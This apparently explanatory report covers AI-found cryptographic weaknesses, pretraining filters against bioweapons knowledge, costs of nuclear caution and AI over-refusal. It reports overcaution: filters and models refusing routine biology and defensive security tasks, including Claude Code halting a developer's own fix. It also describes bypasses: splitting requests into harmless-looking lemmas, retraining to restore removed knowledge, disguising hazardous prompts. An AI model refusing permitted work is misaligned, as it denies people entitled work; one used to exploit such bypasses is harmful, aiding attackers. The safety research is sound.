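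These standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern. One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice encryption.

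The new attack is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. It can still be useless at the sizes people use. As an invented example, let n be the size of the blocks that make up a structured lattice, and suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(16 × log₂ n).

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
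| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,304 steps |

In this example, the new attack has a large advantage at a block size of 4,096 but a large disadvantage at 256, the size used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards increase security by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, and each added block further increases the computation Anthropic's attack requires.

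The real attack is even less practical. Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". By the panel's estimate, even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards, and the visible universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether they can make it practical. It recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also wants NIST to approve more methods based on different mathematics, in case the lattice-based ones are broken.

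The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was gloomier. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), published shortly before the papers appeared, he wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were not really post-quantum, though he accepted that the attack was apparently impractical. The panel's advice is more useful to someone choosing software today, but Aaronson is right that one of the main theoretical reasons for trusting structured lattices is now weaker. Anthropic also said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

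On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. But it told organisations to switch to those standards much faster, probably because of a second set of findings that had little to do with lattices.

### The unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said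 the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The companies have not named the affected methods, explained how the attacks work, given exact dates for the discoveries or said whether they found the same weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported on 6 December in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not publish their methods.

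Officials' statements about the danger seemed to conflict, but they can both be true. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's press release, which described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA and two other American agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The threat described in the press release included future quantum computers as well as the discoveries, and the release was addressed to people whose secrets may have to last for decades. Foreign governments already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and switching to a new encryption method does not protect messages they have already copied.

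Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and his agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. His information came from the Americans through classified channels, so it is unclear how far his agency had checked the result itself.

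The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the rest by studying which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves had been "broken", which to a cryptographer may mean only that an attack is faster than it should be. Valsorda's guess is reasonable but far from certain, because none of the methods on the removal list are approved for these networks anyway, and the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened them.

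### Whether to slow the research

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

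The companies did not announce a pause in their cryptography research. Their joint statement defended the research as a way to give defenders time to act, and cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her argument. Another developer's model will probably do the same before long, and a pause by two American companies would not prevent that.

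A pause could still delay the next attack, which would help if defenders used the time, but it would have to be long. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to the new standards, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. A pause would also interrupt testing of those standards just as everyone hurries to adopt them. Keeping the details of a known attack secret is easier to defend than not looking for new ones.

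Secrecy also does harm. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that the government has left the public to rely on hints from people who may or may not know the facts. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he worries that panic will lead to a hurried switch that takes important systems offline. Bitcoin fell sharply during the week, and an American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that people did not need to hoard food.

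Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did, and Whitehouse called the discovery new.

### Could a model do mathematics but not break codes?

Writing a software exploit is a fairly distinct step after finding a flaw, and models differ a good deal at it. Attacks on public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, have no such separate step for a developer to leave out. The hard part is the mathematics, and once somebody has a fast enough algorithm, using it is mostly programming. The mathematics involved is also too widely used for a developer to drop. Elliptic curves were central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians use lattices throughout number theory and optimisation. Governments have long understood the connection between mathematics and codebreaking,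 and the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States.

The best evidence comes from a footnote in CIRG's assessment. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of a general logic puzzle take exponentially long to solve. The puzzle gives a long list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and asks for a set of answers that satisfies them all. Researchers have since used the refutation to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers. Because the conjecture is about computation in general and not about any encryption scheme, removing every cryptography paper from a model's training data would not obviously have prevented the result.

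This does not prove that the two abilities always come together. Someone still had to see how to turn the refutation into an attack, which takes some knowledge of cryptography. Attacks on ciphers like AES also depend on specialised techniques that most mathematicians never learn, and a model trained without them might be noticeably worse at such attacks. No developer has published a comparison of two similar models, one trained with cryptography and one without. For public-key methods, the gap between two such models would probably be small or short-lived, because the standards are public documents and an attacker could give them to a capable model and explain the goal.

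A company can instead leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse certain uses of it, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing. In one respect this should be easier than with hacking, because there are millions of programs to attack but only a few widely used encryption methods, and few customers have a good reason to ask for a new attack on one of them. A filter can check for the methods' names and for the curves and key sizes in use.

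Someone who wants to break an elliptic curve can avoid the names, though, by asking for a faster way to solve a certain kind of equation, or by dividing the problem into a dozen lemmas that look like a graduate student's homework. Refusing all such questions would make the model much less useful to mathematicians. Refusals also don't stop the company's own staff, who can usually remove them, or people who download a publicly available model and retrain it.

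Refusing too broadly would hurt defenders, because cryptographers come to trust a method by trying to break it. CIRG counted Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" that they are secure, and asked AI companies to report which cryptographic systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. The panel also used AI models to improve Anthropic's attack before estimating what it would cost. Researchers found HAWK's weakness, for example, while it was still a proposal, so nobody had to replace it.

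Checking the results also takes work. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

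In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes than during the switch to new methods, when people can still choose different ones. He made an exception for the possibility that AI defeats all the hard problems, or that the world is what cryptographers call "Minicrypt", where secure encryption is possible only between people who already share a secret key. Better testing would then show that public-key encryption had never been safe, and there would be no other public-key method to switch to.

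## Keeping biological weapons knowledge out of AI models

Developers may be able to keep biological weapons knowledge out of a model without losing much else. Making a biological weapon depends on many facts about particular organisms, and a model learns most of those facts from a small share of its training text. If the developer leaves that text out, the model may never learn them, and it should still be able to write software and explain how vaccines work. Removing the mathematics of codebreaking, by contrast, would also remove much of a model's other mathematics. Since 2025, several groups have tried leaving out the biological text, and have measured what the models lost and how easily somebody could put it back.

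### Filtering the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) but varied which documents they left out.

The researchers used another AI model to list keywords from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched all the training data for those words. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept. The strictest filter removed the rest. A looser version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, and kept those the classifier rated harmless. This reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent. The filtering used less than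 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of biological weapons knowledge, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models only until they passed 50 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the answers side by side, and they measured the probability the model assigned to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

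The group also tried training models on biology text that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This hardly helped and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Putting the knowledge back

Safeguards that developers add to an open-weight model after its main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. Filtering held for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Honest users often retrain models for their own purposes, which can also weaken safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the best of the older safeguards soon stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge.

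*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps takes only about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. Finding the right text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need an expert to choose it.

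The filter gave no protection when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining together with a prompt that supplied the missing information.

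Many models can now search the web, so this is a serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool could search for themselves. That is a good answer if the person is a biologist, but a novice might find the right paper and still need the model to explain it.

### Anthropic's two methods

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent relative to chance, with no loss of useful abilities. Raw accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. If blind guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered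 model beat it by 8.7 points and the filtered one by 5.8. The filter therefore removed a third of the dangerous knowledge that the test could detect, but even the unfiltered model showed little of it.

Filters of this kind depend on sorting documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56 per cent of the documents it flags are harmless. A setting that flagged fewer harmless documents would let more hazardous ones through, and large models can learn from very little hazardous text.

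Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, tried to get round this by confining the knowledge to one part of the network and then deleting that part. They set aside a small share of each layer for biology, and trained the model on three piles of text:

- Text labelled as biology could change only the set-aside part.
- For some of the text labelled as something else, they switched the set-aside part off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
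- The remaining text, which might contain unlabelled biology, could change everything.

At the end they set the biology part to zero. The method tolerates bad labels because, once the biology part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology mostly changes that part too. In a trial with Spanish in place of biology, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they set the Spanish part to zero, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled total.

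In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model. They then retrained each version on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had not lost any knowledge.

| How the model lost its biology | Retraining steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
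| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the set-aside part | 350 | 92 million |

Deleting the set-aside part of the model was as durable as the strictest filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects, but the method took about 5 per cent more computing power. It also gives the developer two models from one training run. Vetted vaccine researchers could use the complete model and everybody else the one without the biology, which would be a firmer form of tiered access than blocking requests. But the experiment used a tiny model and removed biology in general, which is a much larger and easier target than weapons knowledge.

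### Larger models

In 2026 several groups found that filtering training data works better on larger models, even though larger models learn more from each example. As models grow, unfiltered ones improve more on the removed subject than filtered ones do. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, would have needed about 7,000 times the computing power to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one, but it kept its abilities in related fields. Ethan Roland and colleagues, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, as Maiwald and colleagues report.

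All these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had explained what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. The trend with size is encouraging, but the models tested could not search the web or reason through a problem for hours, abilities that would let a leading model do without the missing text.

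### Models of genomes and proteins

Some AI models process genetic sequences instead of prose. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the living world, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open works on proteins, and its developers left out many viral proteins.

In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral sequences, the largest Evo 2 model produced short stretches whose letters matched the real ones about 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random choices from DNA's four letters. In 2025, James Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and found that some of its worrying abilities improved. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to the filter or how much of the lost ability the retraining restored.

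Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, made the missing comparison with a different family of models. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements, while the filtered models' score rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore separated the two capabilities very cleanly, although one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and this type of model is not especially good at viral proteins even without filtering.

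The effect of the filtering did not last once the researchers retrained the models on the missing proteins. They recorded how much computing the filtered models needed to predict viral sequences as well as the unfiltered ones. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the costs assume a chip rented at $4 an hour.

| Size of model | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
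| 8 or 35 million parameters | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The cost rises with model size. It is not a real obstacle now, but Maiwald and colleagues think it could become one for much larger models. The 1946 consultants expected denatured fuel to delay a bomb by years, whereas filtering delays someone who already has the sequences by less than a day. Most of those sequences are public, so the researchers suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. They found some support for controlling data, since a model trained without one family of viruses learned little about it from the others.

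### A drug-design model run in reverse

An older case shows that a model does not have to be general to be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, described an experiment with a model that normally proposed molecules and penalized those likely to be toxic. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still uses to introduce the subject. The molecules existed only on a computer, and making one would have been a separate and difficult job.

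Filtering would not have helped here. Without data on what is poisonous, a model that designs medicines would propose unsafe drugs. The protein models could do without data on viruses because their other work hardly used it. Both tools are narrow, but they differ in whether their useful work needs the dangerous information.

### Novices in the laboratory

The importance of a model's knowledge of biological weapons depends on how much it helps people who lack that knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with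 the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Because only nine people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The partial results slightly favour the models. People who had them got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that a model multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

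Results on computer-based tasks are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no model. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the study partly measured whether people were willing to copy the answer. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants said safeguards gave them little trouble.

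Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks and chat records of the 2025 trial and found that novices' lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which no chatbot can supply, only partly explains why the two studies differ. One task began with a design choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having ordered the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded. But many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

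Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, and at the think tank RAND. Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on attackers' inexperience for protection. That is reasonable advice, though nobody has published a trial of the same size with the newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months, and cautions that researchers do not know whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen in practice. The trials also provide little evidence about trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users.

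### Facts and reasoning

The design choice that so many participants failed at depended mostly on reasoning. The models had to analyse materials that the participants could show them, and they did it badly. Later models did better, and filtering the training data would probably not have prevented that improvement, just as it did not stop the *Deep Ignorance* models from using an abstract they were given.

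Filtering works on facts because a precise fact comes from relatively few documents, which a developer can find and leave out. Models learn to reason from practically all their training text, including mathematics and software, so developers cannot filter out reasoning in the same way. Hacking is hard to filter for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards. Rudeness requires no precise information, so a model can still be rude after examples of rudeness are removed from its training text.

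A model that reasons well enough could rebuild some of the facts a developer removed, but not others. Anyone who can multiply can work out 73 × 91, but nobody can deduce a stranger's telephone number. Much of biology is like the telephone number, because it resulted from evolutionary accidents and people could only discover it by experiment. Related organisms resemble one another, though, so a model could still make educated guesses.

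Some early evidence indicates how good those guesses might be. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further, using only measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's initial performance. The unfiltered model improved less with the same training but stayed ahead. So permitted data partly made up for the missing data, even in a model that does not reason in any ordinary sense.

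OpenAI has begun to test more directly whether a model can predict facts that nobody has shown it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model could not have memorised the answers, so a high score would mean that it can partly predict such facts. However, 21 results are too few to settle much.

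A prediction is still less useful than a fact, because somebody has to check it in a laboratory. If a model can narrow a missing fact down to five candidates, its user has up to five experiments to do instead of one paper to read. The extra work would stop many novices, who fail at most experiments, but it would hardly slow a trained biologist, who could probably find the paper without a model.

As models get better at inference, a developer can widen the filter to cover evidence from which a model might infer the forbidden facts. Most of that evidence is ordinary biology and medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science added only 25 steps to retraining the model and left it worse at all three subjects.

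## What suspicion of nuclear power and of AI has cost

Precautions can do harm, as a filter would if it made an AI model worse at medicine. The harm done by precautions against nuclear power has a much longer record. The largest harm is deaths from air pollution, because coal plants have often generated the electricity that reactors would have. Whether suspicion was justified depends on these harms as well as on the risk.

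### Deaths that reactors prevented

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated that reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal and gas plants would otherwise have generated all of the world's nuclear electricity. They replaced reactors that ran at more than 65 per cent of capacity with coal and the rest with gas, which made the substitute about 95 per cent coal. They then multiplied the electricity by the deaths that each source causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), from mining to waste disposal: 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power.

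A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so by this method it prevents roughly 220 deaths a year. The coal figure could be four times too high or too low, and the estimate of prevented deaths varies with it. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000. By the same method, nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths in 39 years.

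Replying to a critical comment by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or singling out the worst estimates for coal. Their assumption about coal is reasonable for the past, since wind, solar and similar sources supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. It is much weaker for the future, which is why they call their projections to 2050 upper limits.

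The reactors that prevented the 1.84 million deaths were ones that people built despite any suspicion. The harm from suspicion comes from reactors that governments closed early or never built, and it is harder to estimate. Kharecha and Hansen also left out possible deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons, because they thought the uncertainty was too large for a meaningful number.

### What Germany's closures cost

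Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly records to train a machine-learning model that predicted how much each German power station would generate with and without the closures. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to Germans of about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

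In the published version of their paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the closures' cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Their earlier estimate of the death toll may therefore be too high as well. They also assumed that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the closures. If the closures made Germany build wind and solar plants faster, the true cost was lower.

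Kharecha and Hansen's method gives a similar order of magnitude. They estimate that German reactors prevented 117,000 deaths in 39 years, or 3,000 a year, but this figure covers the whole fleet and includes decades when coal plants supplied more of the alternative power. The published German study concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

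### How much of the opposition was about weapons

The weapons link explains very little of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues attribute nuclear phase-outs largely to worries about waste and accidents. German protests began in the 1970s and grew after fallout from Chernobyl reached the country in 1986. A government that included the Green Party later planned to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures, then reversed itself within months of Fukushima, after about 250,000 people had protested. Many Germans had also marched against nuclear missiles in the 1980s, so the weapons link probably helped to build the movement, but the Fukushima accident provided no new evidence about the spread of nuclear weapons.

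In the United States, financial problems contributed more to the decline of nuclear power than fear of accidents or weapons did. Electricity companies cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast, interest rates were high and construction was running late. The decline began several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Protesters and new safety rules caused some of the delays, but few of those disputes were about the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

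The bomb may have indirectly increased the fear of reactor accidents. People first learned about radiation from Hiroshima and from the fallout of weapons tests, and some believed that a power station could explode like a bomb, which its dilute fuel cannot do. If this made them more afraid of accidents, part of the cost of that fear comes from a mistaken idea of how reactors and bombs are connected, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

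Some harms are clearly due to the weapons link, and they are smaller. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada's withdrawal delayed a roughly 200-megawatt reactor in Rajasthan. Assuming the reactor would have run two-thirds of the time and coal replaced its output, Kharecha and Hansen's figures imply about 30 deaths for each year of delay.

### The American decision to stop reprocessing

The most important American decision about civilian nuclear power to come directly from the weapons link concerned only reprocessing. In October 1976 President Ford announced that the United States should not reprocess commercial fuel until there was good reason to think the world could control the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, but neither president asked for reactors to close. India had made its explosive from reprocessed fuel, and several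 other countries were trying to buy reprocessing plants. Both presidents thought it would be hard to tell those countries that they did not need plutonium while American companies were preparing to sell it.

The main loser was Allied-General Nuclear Services, which had spent a few hundred million dollars on a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The plant never reprocessed any commercial fuel. But the reprocessing industry was already in trouble. A plant at West Valley, New York, had stopped reprocessing in 1972 after six years, and its owner gave it up when new safety requirements made reopening too expensive. General Electric had built another plant in Illinois and concluded in 1974 that it would not work.

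President Reagan lifted the ban on reprocessing spent fuel in 1981, but no company came forward to do it. Investors may have feared that a later president would change the policy again, so their reluctance does not prove that reprocessing was unprofitable. Later cost studies are better evidence. In 2003 Matthew Bunn, Steve Fetter, John Holdren and Bob van der Zwaan calculated that reprocessing for existing reactors would pay only if uranium cost more than about $360 a kilogram, roughly ten times its price at the time. The recovered plutonium replaces some fresh uranium, but that uranium is worth less than it costs to handle the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

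Other countries mostly ignored the American example. France expanded its plant at La Hague, Britain approved a large new one in 1978, and Japan opened its first in 1977 after persuading Carter to allow it. Japan began a bigger plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and was still trying to finish it thirty years later. West Germany abandoned a planned plant in 1989, but mainly because of protests and because sending fuel to France was cheaper. Britain now intends to bury the plutonium from its reprocessing.

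The United States therefore seems to have saved money by stopping reprocessing, while its reactors kept generating electricity. This was partly luck, because many planners in the 1970s expected uranium to become scarce, and if they had been right, giving up plutonium would have been expensive. Some supporters of reprocessing also blame Carter for the used fuel that has piled up at American power stations. But reprocessing also leaves highly radioactive waste that needs a permanent burial site, and the country has never opened one for commercial waste.

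### Refusals of legitimate work

For AI, most of the measured costs are honest requests that a model, or a separate filter in front of it, refused.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help make a protein, with no mention that the sequence in the attached file was a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

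Most of these refusals came from filters that seemed to react to the wording of a request. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4 per cent. Some refusals may be defensible, since Wintermute and colleagues do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, but it is harder to defend blocking the antivenom request while allowing the toxin request.

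A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 questions about protein design, varying only how dangerous the protein or its organism was. Refusal rates ran from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate and refused almost everything, so it barely distinguished harmless proteins from dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best, although six models refused more often.

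Better filters can block fewer harmless requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a filter built for biology that stopped 98.9 per cent of hazardous test requests and only 1 per cent of harmless ones about proteins, whereas a general-purpose filter stopped 11.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The biology filter stopped only 92 per cent of hazardous requests when the researchers disguised them as legitimate research. Experts still tend to be wrongly blocked most often. The filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of questions on an easier chemistry test and 26 per cent on a much harder one, though larger filters made fewer such mistakes.

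Defenders of computer networks have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to three AI models while defending live computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall and 43.8 per cent of those about making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the claims of permission, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7 per cent. The models probably associated such claims with people trying to trick them. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

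The problem persists. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. The tool found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have required showing identification and waiting several working days. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that he finished the job with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and that the safeguards had stopped him even though Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems. This is one person's experience, but an attacker could have switched models too, without applying for an exemption.

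*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its technical content, including how much it would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender and how often honest users ask for it. This would be better than banning whole topics, but it would not make it much easier to decide on requests to find vulnerabilities, which score highly on all three of these measures.

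None of these studies measures harm in lives or money. A biologist whose request a model refuses may rephrase the question, use another model or do the work by hand. The delay could be ten minutes or a month. An automated system that runs a long series of steps may stop when it meets a refusal.

### Delayed releases

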